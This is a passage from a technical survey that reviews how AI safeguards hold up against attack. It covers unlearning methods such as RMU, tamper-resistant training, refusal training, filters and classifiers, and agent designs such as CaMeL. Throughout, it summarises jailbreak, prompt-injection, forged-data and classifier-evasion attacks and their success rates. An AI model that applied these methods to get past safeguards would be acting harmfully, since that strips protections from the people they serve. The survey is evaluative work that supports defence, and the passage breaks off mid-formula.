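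Pham and colleagues erased ten kinds of object, including churches, parachutes and golf balls, and checked the results with an image classifier. The classifier recognised the object in 78% of the original generator's pictures. Averaged over the seven erasure methods, this fell to 10% after erasure and rose to 58% with the artificial words. The average with the artificial words ranged from 40% for Selective Amnesia to 80% for Safe Latent Diffusion. The researchers also erased artists' styles and asked 50 people how well pictures matched those styles. Pictures made with the artificial words got higher ratings than those from the original generator.

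Pham and colleagues tested whether the attacker's example pictures had taught the model the concept afresh. They trained two small generators on handwritten digits and left one digit out of the second generator's training data. The same kind of search worked significantly worse for the missing digit, which suggests that it mostly finds what the model already has. The attack recovered no churches or springer spaniels after erasure with Forget-Me-Not, though it recovered parachutes 93% of the time. Either the method really had removed some objects or the attack needed more work.

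These results disprove the claim of permanent removal. They matter less when a company keeps its generator on its own servers and accepts only ordinary text, because customers then can't enter a list of numbers. But later attacks use ordinary text, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes one that finds a suitable prompt without any access to the image generator.

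### RMU and the WMDP benchmark

For language models, the main concern is knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) measures this knowledge with several thousand multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions cover topics close to the dangerous knowledge, so that the researchers could publish them without helping attackers. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average.

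They also developed an unlearning method, first under the name CUT and later, in modified form, as RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). It works on a model's activations, the numbers that its layers pass on while it reads a text. RMU retrains a few layers to minimise the sum of two terms:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{forget}}\lVert M_\theta(x)-c\,u\rVert^2}_{\text{scramble hazardous topics}}+\alpha\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{retain}}\lVert M_\theta(x)-M_{\text{ref}}(x)\rVert^2}_{\text{leave everything else alone}}$$

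$M_\theta(x)$ is the activations of the model being trained, and $M_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is those of the original model. The first term pushes the activations for hazardous texts towards a fixed noise vector $u$, with strength $c$, so that later layers receive noise. The second term keeps the activations for harmless texts where they were, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. CUT had the same structure but pushed the activations towards those of a novice in the subject.

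CUT lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on computer security. The model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. CUT was less precise on neighbouring subjects, lowering the score on ordinary virology questions from 52.4% to 22.9%.

Li, Pan and colleagues claimed that attackers could not recover the knowledge, and offered two tests as evidence. In the first, they trained simple linear classifiers to read the right answers from the model's activations, and these did only slightly better than guessing. In the second, which used only two prompts, they ran GCG, an automated search for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a request. On a larger model, GCG made the original version comply within 50 steps, but the unlearned version still produced only gibberish after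 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours of computing.

Li, Pan and colleagues limited their claim for RMU to models that stay on a company's servers. They reported that further training brought the computer security knowledge back, and wrote that anyone could trivially restore it in a downloadable model, so retraining an RMU model doesn't refute their claim. But they also argued that an unlearned model is safer than one that refuses, because it would have no dangerous knowledge to reveal even after a jailbreak, and that argument depends on unlearning actually removing the knowledge.

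### Testing whether the knowledge is gone

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested RMU with full access to the model, which they acknowledged was more access than RMU's inventors had assumed. They compared it with NPO, an unlearning method that trains a model not to give unwanted answers, and with DPO, which they used to train the model to refuse questions on the same topics. The original model scored 64.4% on the biology questions. The table gives the scores after each protection and each kind of attack.

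| Attack | RMU | NPO | DPO (refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading answers from the middle layers | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Retraining on five examples from the forbidden subject | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Changing activations while the model runs | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Adding an optimised text before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Deleting a small share of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |

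RMU held up best against reading answers from the activations, the attack most like its inventors' own test. It held up worst when Łucki and colleagues changed the activations, which restored the full original score. This attack adds no knowledge of biology and doesn't change the weights, so the knowledge must still have been in the model. Retraining on just ten examples from harmless areas of biology also raised RMU's score to 61.6%. By these measures, RMU was no harder to undo than refusal training.

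The optimised texts came from an improved version of GCG. Łucki and colleagues explain that the noise RMU puts into the activations easily disrupts ordinary GCG. RMU had blocked a particular attack, much as gradient masking blocks PGD on an image classifier, so the 2,500 failed steps were weak evidence that the knowledge was gone.

NPO held up better, though its score on the general test fell from 58.1% to 52.1%. A high score on multiple-choice questions also doesn't mean the model will be useful to an attacker. Łucki and colleagues took whichever of the four options the model gave the highest probability as its answer, even if the model could not write a sensible sentence. After some of the optimised texts, the model talked normally again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident.

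For a more direct test of removal, Deeb and Roger took the facts a model should have forgotten, split them at random into two sets, retrained the model on one set and tested it on the other. Testing it on the same facts used for retraining would prove little, since the model may simply have learned them again. The facts were largely independent, so knowing when one event happened didn't help with the date of another. If scores on the second set recover, the retraining must have uncovered knowledge that was still in the model.

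Each test used 628 facts for retraining and 157 for evaluation, mostly with Llama 3, an open model with eight billion parameters. Deeb and Roger measured the recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts the model had learned in its original training, all three unlearning methods they tried, including RMU, had recovery rates of at least 88% when unlearning reduced the model's accuracy elsewhere by no more than 5%. Stronger unlearning often failed too, even when it ruined the model for other purposes.

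The result was different for facts the researchers had added themselves. They trained the model on invented names and birth years, then applied the unlearning methods. The recovery rate was still high for RMU, but it was below 35% for the other two methods. Guessing among four options would give at least 25%, so those methods had come close to real removal. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge added late is superficial and easier to reverse. Some unlearning benchmarks use invented facts for convenience, and this result, though from a single dataset, suggests that such benchmarks can make a method look better than it is.

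The test could miss hidden facts if a method hid each one separately, in a different part of the model, because uncovering one set wouldn't help uncover the other. Deeb and Roger built a model in which some birth years were hidden and others remained available. Retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden ones from 35% to 83%, but they don't know how well this result applies to hiding that arises naturally. The test is also hard to apply to skills such as programming, because nobody can divide a skill into independent facts.

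The studies above did not limit the attacker to what a public chat service allows. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), some of whom also created WMDP, imposed that limit in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. They hired experienced testers to talk to an RMU model through a chat window, with no view of its internals. They took 43 of the biology questions and removed the multiple-choice options, so the model had to write out the answer. The testers spent 240 hours in total and could choose which questions to work on.

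The human testers succeeded on 11 more questions than six automated attacks combined, a difference of 25.6 percentage points. About 86% of their successful conversations took more than one message, whereas the automated attacks had only one. The average success took 20.5 minutes, even though the testers had no technical background in biosecurity. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the automated attacks ran with default settings and the testers had plenty of time. But the recovered answers are the clearest break of RMU in these studies, because the testers used a chat window, the kind of access RMU's inventors had assumed attackers would have.

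*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, covers thirteen methods. It notes that those that act only while the model runs, for example by altering its input or filtering its reasoning, preserve general ability but may leave the underlying knowledge intact. Methods that change the weights usually rely on a question-and-answer test as sufficient evidence that the knowledge is gone, an assumption that failed for RMU.

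### Safeguards meant to survive retraining

A developer of an open-weight model needs a safeguard that an attacker can't simply train away. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which applies the idea of adversarial training to the weights:

1. Give the model an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning or refusal training.
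2. Simulate an attacker who retrains the model for a number of steps.
3. Measure how much of the safeguard is left after the attack, and adjust the original model so that more would survive.
4. Penalise any loss of general ability, and repeat with other simulated attacks.

When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model in step 3 for making the attacker's errors large, it learned to make them large for only the first few retraining steps, after which the attacker recovered quickly. They got better results by rewarding the model for staying maximally uncertain about hazardous text.

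They stated their threat model clearly. The attacker can change the weights at will but has only enough computing power for about 500 steps of retraining, far less than it would take to build a new model. The claim does not cover jailbreaks. They tested TAR against up to 26 attacks, including some added after those attacks broke earlier versions, and reported that it was much more resistant than any of twelve other safeguards.

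Their headline figure averaged over all the attacks, but robustness depends on the most successful one. Deeb and Roger point out that the TAR paper itself shows a weakness against parameter-efficient retraining, a common technique that trains only a small number of parameters. Łucki and colleagues say that TAR stops some retraining attacks but has no effect on others.

Qi, Wei and colleagues then re-examined TAR and a similar safeguard called RepNoise in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They found that small changes in the test setup, such as shuffling the attacker's training examples or running the same attack with different standard software, could reverse the result. An attacker can make such changes with no extra effort, and any sensible threat model would allow them. Deeb and Roger similarly found that, after they tried a wide range of training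 settings, a model protected with RepNoise recovered as well as an unprotected one.

An attacker can often get past these safeguards without retraining the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, note that the safeguards assume an attacker has to teach the model harmful behaviour, although most models learned a great deal about harmful subjects in their original training. Simple, well-known attacks that nobody had systematically tried on these safeguards raised success rates on three benchmarks of harmful requests from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. This doesn't refute TAR's claim, because Tamirisa and colleagues had excluded jailbreaks, but a developer who relied on TAR alone would still have been exposed to attacks that are easier than retraining.

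Developers of open-weight models may not know how dangerous their models are without safeguards. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public evidence that the leading developers rigorously test what their models can do after someone removes the safeguards. Such a test doesn't require knowing how robust the safeguards are, because it assumes the attack succeeds and measures the resulting danger.

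### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

The most direct way to keep knowledge out of a model is to leave it out of the training data. Deeb and Roger dismissed this as impractical because it means filtering an enormous amount of text and then training the model again from scratch. Li, Pan and colleagues objected that users could add the knowledge back by retraining.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and measured how much retraining an attacker would need. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, roughly the length of 2,000 books. They reported that this was more than ten times the resistance of earlier safeguards added after training, and they saw no loss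 of unrelated abilities.

Giving both numbers makes the claim easier to interpret, because a step can process a few sentences or a whole book. TAR's limit of 500 steps means little without the amount of text per step. There is also good reason to expect filtered models to do better, since they never learned the material and unrelated text can't uncover it. Ten unrelated examples can uncover knowledge that RMU has hidden, but to attack a filtered model, someone has to collect documents on the subject and train the model on them. The figure comes from the attacks that O'Brien and colleagues tried, and a more efficient way of retraining could lower it.

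O'Brien and colleagues also report a weakness that attackers can exploit without retraining the model. A filtered model can still read and reason about dangerous information it wasn't trained on, so it can use what a search tool finds or what an attacker who already has the right documents pastes into the prompt. They therefore recommend combining filtering with other defences. A company that runs the model itself can control which documents and search tools it uses, but nobody can do that for a copy on an attacker's own computer.

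## Refusal training and filters, and attackers who keep searching

A company that keeps its model on its own servers has more defenses than a developer who publishes the weights. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, check every message with a filter, and close the accounts of customers who misuse it. An attacker can only send text, but can easily reword a refused request and try again.

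In a jailbreak, the user tries to get help that the company has trained the model to refuse or set up filters to block. Prompt injection targets the user, whose AI agent (a model that can use tools such as an email account) receives an attacker's instructions through outside material such as a web page.

### What each defence assumes

Refusal training uses many examples of harmful requests paired with refusals. It relies on the model also recognising harmful requests in forms it has never seen. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) measured how often this fails in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. GCG, an automated string search, succeeded on 88.7% of harmful requests against a refusal-trained version of Mistral 7B, a small open model.

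Developers can also train a model on known attacks, but this approach relies on future attacks resembling past ones. GCG succeeded only 7.8% of the time against a version of Mistral trained to withstand it, but two attacks in which another language model writes the jailbreak succeeded on 60% and 69% of requests.

Zou and colleagues wanted a defence that didn't depend on the attack at all. Their circuit breakers are a relative of the unlearning method RMU and work on the model's activations while it produces a harmful answer. Let $h(x)$ be the original model's activations on a text $x$, and $h'(x)$ those of the model in training. The training minimises

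$$c_s\,\underbrace{\max\big(0,\cos(h'(x_s),h(x_s))\big)}_{\text{harmful text } x_s}+c_r\,\underbrace{\lVert h'(x_r)-h(x_r)\rVert_2}_{\text{harmless text } x_r}$$

where $c_s$ and $c_r$ are weights. The first term turns the activations for harmful text at right angles to their old direction, so that the model produces gibberish or stops. The second leaves everything else alone. Zou and colleagues called the method "attack-agnostic", reasoning that a harmful answer needs the same internal states whatever prompt led to it. On Llama 3, the average success rate over ten tests fell from 38.1% to 3.8%.

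This assumes that every route to a harmful answer passes through states like those in the training data. A month later, in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) made a few simple changes to one of the attacks that Zou and colleagues had tried, and it succeeded every time. The attack changes the numbers that represent the input inside the model, which a customer typing text can't do. Zou and colleagues had called this attacker unrealistically strong, but they had also reported success rates of only 10% to 16% for it, so Schwinn's result contradicted their figures. Schwinn acknowledged that the result might not carry over to attacks using ordinary text.

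Filters are separate programs, often small language models, that read the input, the output or both and block what looks dangerous. They depend on harm being recognisable from that text.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of search

In April 2025 Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, reported that they had got past all eight defences they tried, each time with a success rate above 50%. The larger study that Nasr and colleagues released that October, and later presented at the USENIX Security conference, covered jailbreaks as well. It examined twelve defences of four types:

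- Prompting defences add text to the model's instructions. Spotlighting marks which text to trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material, and RPO adds wording that an optimiser has chosen to prevent jailbreaks.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign retrain the model using examples of attacks or harmful answers.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are filters.
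- Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden test that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

In every attack, the attacker proposed candidate texts, scored how well they worked and used the best to write the next batch. The attacks differed in how they generated candidates. One method calculated gradients, as PGD does for images, but Nasr and colleagues found this unreliable for text, where a small change of wording can have large and unpredictable effects. Another used reinforcement learning to train a language model to suggest the kinds of attack that work. The third was an evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrote the most promising candidates. The fourth was an online competition with over 500 participants.

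For each defence, the researchers chose the method that seemed most likely to succeed. Reinforcement learning broke Circuit Breakers on 100% of a standard set of harmful requests, this time with ordinary text, and RPO on 98%. It also succeeded in every case tried against StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, it got the model to do the attacker's task instead of the user's, with over 80% accuracy. The evolutionary search produced the 96% success rate against Meta-SecAlign. Fixed attacks had succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, but the evolutionary search succeeded over 95% of the time.

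The fixed-attack figures depend heavily on the model behind the defence. The table compares seven of the defences on one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one benchmark, AgentDojo. The search could make up to 800 queries per target.

| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
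| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

PIGuard resisted best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded even without a defence, so any defence added to that model would have earned a perfect score. The adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time against undefended GPT-5 Mini and 47% when Spotlighting protected it. Nasr and colleagues expect that an attacker with a larger budget would defeat these combinations, but they didn't test this.

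When tested against filters, their search received the filter's confidence score after every attempt. Most real attackers would not have this advantage, because a commercial product would normally reveal only whether it had blocked the message.

MELON is an example of a defence that works less well once attackers know its design. It runs the agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a harmless dummy task. If the agent takes the same action both times, the outside material probably caused it, and MELON raises an alarm. On Llama 3.3, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know the design, because it happened to find injections that worked only in the real run. When the attacker knew the design and searched for such injections deliberately, the success rate rose to 95%.

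In the competition, people attacked defended agents without knowing which defence, if any, was in place. People and the automated search both attacked 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on each combination, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. This comparison favours the people, since hundreds of them could try each target and the search ran only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

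The competition's results look very different as a share of attempts. On one version of Gemini, MELON cut the share of submissions that succeeded from 11.1% to 0.4%, which on its own would make MELON look like a strong defence.

### Attackers who learn from each refusal

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured how much an attacker gains from repeated attempts. Each of its 21 scenarios gives a model a job, such as sorting support tickets without revealing a referral code. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro played both attacker and defender in 945 contests. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and remembered all of them, while the defender started each round with no memory of earlier ones, as a chatbot does in a new conversation.

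After one round, the attack success rate was 0% against Claude and GPT and 1.0% against Gemini. After 15 rounds, it was 7.9% against Claude, 9.5% against GPT and 16.8% against Gemini, and it was still rising. A developer who tested each scenario once could therefore have measured correctly and still reported near-perfect security.

Attackers gained from learning from earlier attempts as well as from having more of them. On three scenarios, an attacker who had 15 attempts and could see its earlier ones and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while an attacker with as many attempts but no memory of them won none. In a separate test, giving the defender a memory cut the attacker's success rate from 57% to 31%, but real attackers can often avoid this by starting a new conversation.

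Jain and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks that had been successful. These attacks worked 67% of the time against the model they had originally succeeded against, but only 12% of the time against the other two. A benchmark made of old attacks has the same weakness, since most of those attacks were developed against other models.

An overall rate can also hide which attacks a defence stops. Claude gave away a secret password in 30 of 60 follow-up contests, compared with 6 for GPT and 3 for Gemini. In a scenario with forged authority, Gemini failed 26 times, GPT once and Claude never. When the researchers told the defenders to trust the original task over later additions, successful attacks in two forged-authority scenarios fell from 23 in 90 contests to none. The instruction made no difference in the password scenario.

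### Attackers who forge data

Most defences against prompt injection try to stop an agent from obeying instructions in outside material. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker who gives no instructions but plants text that the agent mistakes for trusted data, such as the name of an email's sender or the result of an earlier check. The agent carries on with the user's task but acts on false information. For example, it might approve a malicious change to a program because the planted text falsely shows that it has already reviewed the code.

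Choi and colleagues ran 935 ordinary injections and 108 of these data attacks on agents that used GPT-5.2. The injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, with or without an added defence. The data attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against the undefended agent and between 22% and 50% of the time against all but one of the defended agents. A filter that caught about a third of the injected instructions missed all of the forged data.

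This doesn't refute a defence that promises only to stop injected instructions. But its users want an agent that doesn't do what a stranger wants, whether the stranger gives it an order or tells it a lie. The near-zero figures for injected instructions also come from a fixed set of attacks, so an adaptive attacker would probably do better.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's filters against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons came with a more careful claim than most of the defences above. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model uses it to write thousands of example requests and answers, which other models translate, paraphrase and rewrite in the form of known jailbreaks. The developers train two classifiers on these examples.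 One checks the user's message, and the other checks the answer word by word as the model writes it and can stop it before it is finished.

The claim in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) concerns universal jailbreaks, meaning single methods that work on most harmful requests in a domain. Sharma and colleagues argue that a beginner trying to make a weapon needs reliable, detailed answers to many different questions, so an attack that extracts one answer does much less harm. They invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, set ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000. By the company's own account, 183 people actively took part and spent more than 3,000 hours on it over two months. None of them got answers to all ten questions that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

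The programmer Simon Willison objected that a jailbreak would have exposed a worrying gap even if it worked on only some of the questions. Some jailbreaks did partly succeed, though nobody got fully detailed answers to more than six questions.

The system that survived this test was a prototype that refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Sharma and colleagues then built a more usable version, which raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. They evaluated its robustness with an automated test of 10,000 generated jailbreaks, of which 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% without the classifiers. The 3,000 hours of human testing were spent on the prototype, so they aren't direct evidence that the more usable version is robust.

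In February 2025 Anthropic opened a model protected by classifiers to the public for a week and invited people to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic estimates that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got it to answer all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline. The company had already said that the classifiers might not stop every universal jailbreak, so the results didn't refute its claim, but they gave outsiders a rough idea of how much effort an attack takes.

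The challenge was easier in some ways than a real attack would be for a criminal. Participants had a program that checked whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone making a real weapon would have to try the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week and didn't block people who repeatedly triggered them.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to the first version. Attackers had beaten that version by spreading a request across harmless-looking text, or by having the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the question. The new version therefore reads each answer together with the conversation that led to it. It first runs a low-compute check on the model's activations and sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier.

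Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system and found no universal jailbreak. They found one "high-risk vulnerability", which Cunningham and colleagues define as an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the usual detail. This partly addresses Willison's objection, because Cunningham and colleagues now also report attacks that fall short of universal.

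The comparison with the old system is less certain than it looks. The old system had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, and the new one had 1 in 198,000. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also contrast the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own version of the old system refused only 0.073% of real traffic. The reduction in computation, more than 95%, is much clearer.

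These figures describe what human testers achieved. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute then built an automated search that relies only on whether the classifier flagged each attempt. They used it to find a universal jailbreak for the classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 in November 2025 (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, 2026). The search took 660,000 queries and cost $330. Anthropic confirmed that the result would have met the standard of its bounty programme. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) later tested this kind of attack on three Claude models with 25 harmful biology requests. The attack evaded the latest deployed classifier 92% to 100% of the time, and the models lost less than 5% of their ability.

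The $330 figure excludes months of research. Davies and colleagues also used accounts that were exempt from bans, and they relied on a human-written jailbreak to overcome the model's own refusals. An ordinary account would probably have been banned for its many flagged messages long before the search finished. They point out that the classifiers are meant to stop less skilled attackers with smaller budgets, and the results from human testers still support that narrower claim. Against a well-funded team, much of the protection has to come from monitoring accounts, and neither set of classifier tests measured how well that works.

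### Whether layers fail together

Companies usually combine refusal training with several filters, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Suppose two layers let through shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of a set of attacks, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their failures. The share that gets past both is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If each of two layers misses 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, 1% of attacks get through both. If the failures have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% get through. The second layer still helps, but much less than it would with independent failures.

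Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, point out that the formula applies only when both layers receive the same text. An adaptive attacker writes a different text for each defence, so testing defences one at a time shows which harmful requests are vulnerable, but not whether a single text could get past every defence. Measuring how much protection a complete stack provides requires attacking all its layers together.

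They did this with seven safeguards on two older open models. On the main model, they ran the same attack twice with no safeguard on 100 harmful requests, and the two runs' successes had a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards had a correlation measurably above that. The safeguards tended to fail on the same requests, but much of this was because some requests are easier to get answered than others. The study couldn't show that any two mechanisms share a particular weakness.

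A classifier built on a language model provided nearly all the protection, cutting the attack success rate from 74% to 3%. Five of the other six safeguards made no measurable difference. One of those five could tell ordinary harmful requests from harmless ones very well but blocked none of the attacks. A second kind of attack got past the language-model classifier 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget. Wherever the comparison was precise enough to tell, the full stack let through more attacks than predicted from the rates measured for each safeguard separately. It also refused 83% of harmless test requests, rather than the predicted 60%.

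Cunningham and colleagues have more encouraging evidence. The errors made by their check on the model's activations and their separate classifier were more independent of each other than those of two separate classifiers, and the combination caught more jailbreaks than either alone. But they measured this on about 7,000 recorded exchanges and tuned the combination on the same data. The result shows that the two layers miss different old attacks, which is useful against people who copy jailbreaks from the internet, but it leaves open how the combination would fare against someone attacking both layers at once.

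McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026), in *STACK*, tested an attacker who keeps searching against an open model with one filter for inputs and another for outputs. Three standard attacks never succeeded on a set of clearly dangerous requests. When the researchers worked out how to beat each component in turn and combined those methods, they succeeded on 71% of the requests. They could see which component had blocked each attempt, and they recommend that companies hide this. Hiding it would only partly help, because an attack developed entirely on a stand-in system still succeeded on 33%. The filters were set to refuse 15% of harmless requests, so filters practical enough to use would probably be weaker.

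### Defences by design

The defences so far depend on a model recognising an attack or resisting it. CaMeL, a design from 2025 for protecting agents against prompt injection, assumes that a model reading hostile text may be fooled and tries to limit the damage. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how it works:

1. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a plan of action.
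2. A second model reads the outside material but can't use any tools.
3. Ordinary software carries out the plan. It keeps track of where each piece of data came from and checks a set of rules before every action.

The model that writes the plan never reads injected instructions, so they can't add a step to it. If an injection changes an email address, the software can detect that the address came from an untrusted document and refuse to send anything there. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, this stopped nearly all the injections in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of the twelve defenses they tested because the attack they used was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They also said these designs suit only some tasks and noticeably reduce usefulness.

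Choi and colleagues tested three versions of CaMeL against forged data. The version that split the work between two models without tracking the data let 25.0% of the attacks through. The version that tracked data under the normal rules let 23.1% through, partly because a bug made it lose track of where some data came from. The strict version stopped all 108 attacks, but the agent completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent. With Progent, which restricts an agent's actions by rules without splitting the work between models, the agent completed 81.4% of its tasks, but 22.2% of the attacks succeeded.

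Some of the lost usefulness may be recoverable. CaMeL plans how to handle a tool's output before seeing it, so it must know the output's format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to groups of agents, found that CaMeL performed reasonably only after the researchers added full descriptions of these formats. They consider this a modest job that a developer does once for each set of tools. It is harder to write rules that block every harmful action and still allow the useful ones. The design is also poorly suited to an agent that must decide its next step from what it has just read.

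CaMeL also can't stop jailbreaks. It protects the user's request from outside interference, and in a jailbreak the request itself is the attack.

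## How scoring errors make a defence look robust

Most of the defences above failed because an attacker used an attack their inventors had not tried. Others look strong because someone measured the results wrongly.

### Averages that hide the worst case

Some defences aim to stop a model from revealing whose data it was trained on. In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a record and tries to work out whether it was in the training data. If the model was trained on the records of an HIV clinic's patients, correctly identifying a person's record as training data reveals their diagnosis. Testers usually run the attack on a whole dataset, adjust it so that it wrongly flags at most one in 1,000 of the records that weren't used for training, and report the share of training records it identifies.

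That share is a poor measure of any one person's risk. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) show this in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*. They used 20,000 undefended classifiers, each trained on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training images, to measure the risk to each image separately. The attack identified 4% of the training images across the dataset, but it identified the most exposed image 99.9% of the time. The most exposed images tended to have wrong labels or odd content, such as a boat on land.

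They also describe an absurd "defence" that passes the usual test. It announces whether one particular person's record was in the training data and reveals nothing else. For a dataset of $|D|$ records, any attack's true-positive rate (the share of training records it identifies) and false-positive rate (the share of outsiders it accuses) satisfy

$$\text{TPR}\le\text{FPR}+\frac{1}{|D|}.$$

With 50,000 records, the attacker's advantage is at most 0.002 percentage points. Adding more records makes the defence look even better, although that one person still has no privacy.

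Few testers can train thousands of models, so Aerni and colleagues trained 64 per defence and planted 500 "canaries", records designed to be about as exposed as the worst natural ones. The canaries have to suit the defence. Mislabelled images work well for testing ordinary training, but a method that learns mostly without labels hardly memorises them, so the team tested that method with images unlike the rest of the dataset.

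Measured leakage rose by a factor of 2 to more than 50 across the five defences they tested, partly because they also adapted the attack to two of them. One defence trains its final model only on synthetic images. It looked like one of the most private of the five by the usual average, but the attack identified 72.2% of its canaries, the second-worst result.

The original papers also used weak baselines. They compared their defences with DP-SGD, which adds noise during training, but only with versions that had at most 80% accuracy on ordinary images. Aerni and colleagues tuned DP-SGD to reach 91%, which made its mathematical guarantee meaningless. Defences with similar accuracy still leaked at least 5.5 times as much as this tuned version.

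Averages can also mislead when testers run several attacks. Suppose a classifier faces two attacks on the same four images:

| Image | Answer under attack A | Answer under attack B | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 2 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 3 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 4 | Right | Right | Right |
| **Accuracy** | 50% | 50% | 25% |

A tester who averages each attack separately and reports the more successful one will publish a robust accuracy of 50%. An attacker who can try both will fool the classifier on three of the four images. If $r(x,a)$ is 1 when the classifier gets image $x$ right under attack $a$ and 0 otherwise, then for $n$ images

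$$\frac1n\sum_x\min_a r(x,a)\;\le\;\min_a\frac1n\sum_x r(x,a).$$

The right figure to report is worst-case accuracy, the share of images the model classifies correctly under every attack. It differs most from the separate averages for each attack when the attacks succeed on different images. If attack A fooled only images 1 and 2 out of four, and attack B only images 3 and 4, both averages would be 50% but worst-case accuracy would be zero. The separate averages are fairer only for an attacker who gets a single attempt and can't test attacks beforehand, and a white-box attacker can always test them.

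### Judges that miss successful attacks

Scoring an image classifier is easy because every picture has a correct label. With a chatbot, testers usually use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful enough to count as a successful attack.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such a judge errs. The researchers' organisation, FAR.AI, ranks commercial models by how well they resist jailbreaks. Its judge counts an answer as a success only if it complies with the request, stays on the subject and contains enough of the expected harmful content. Measured against human labels on 600 answers, the judge counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes (false positives) and missed 23.6% of successful ones (false negatives).

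A judge like this usually makes a model look safer than it is, but a tester who knows the error rates can correct for them. Let $\alpha$ be the true attack success rate, and FP and FN the two error rates. The judge will report

$$\text{observed}=\alpha(1-\text{FN})+(1-\alpha)\,\text{FP},$$

and solving for the true rate gives

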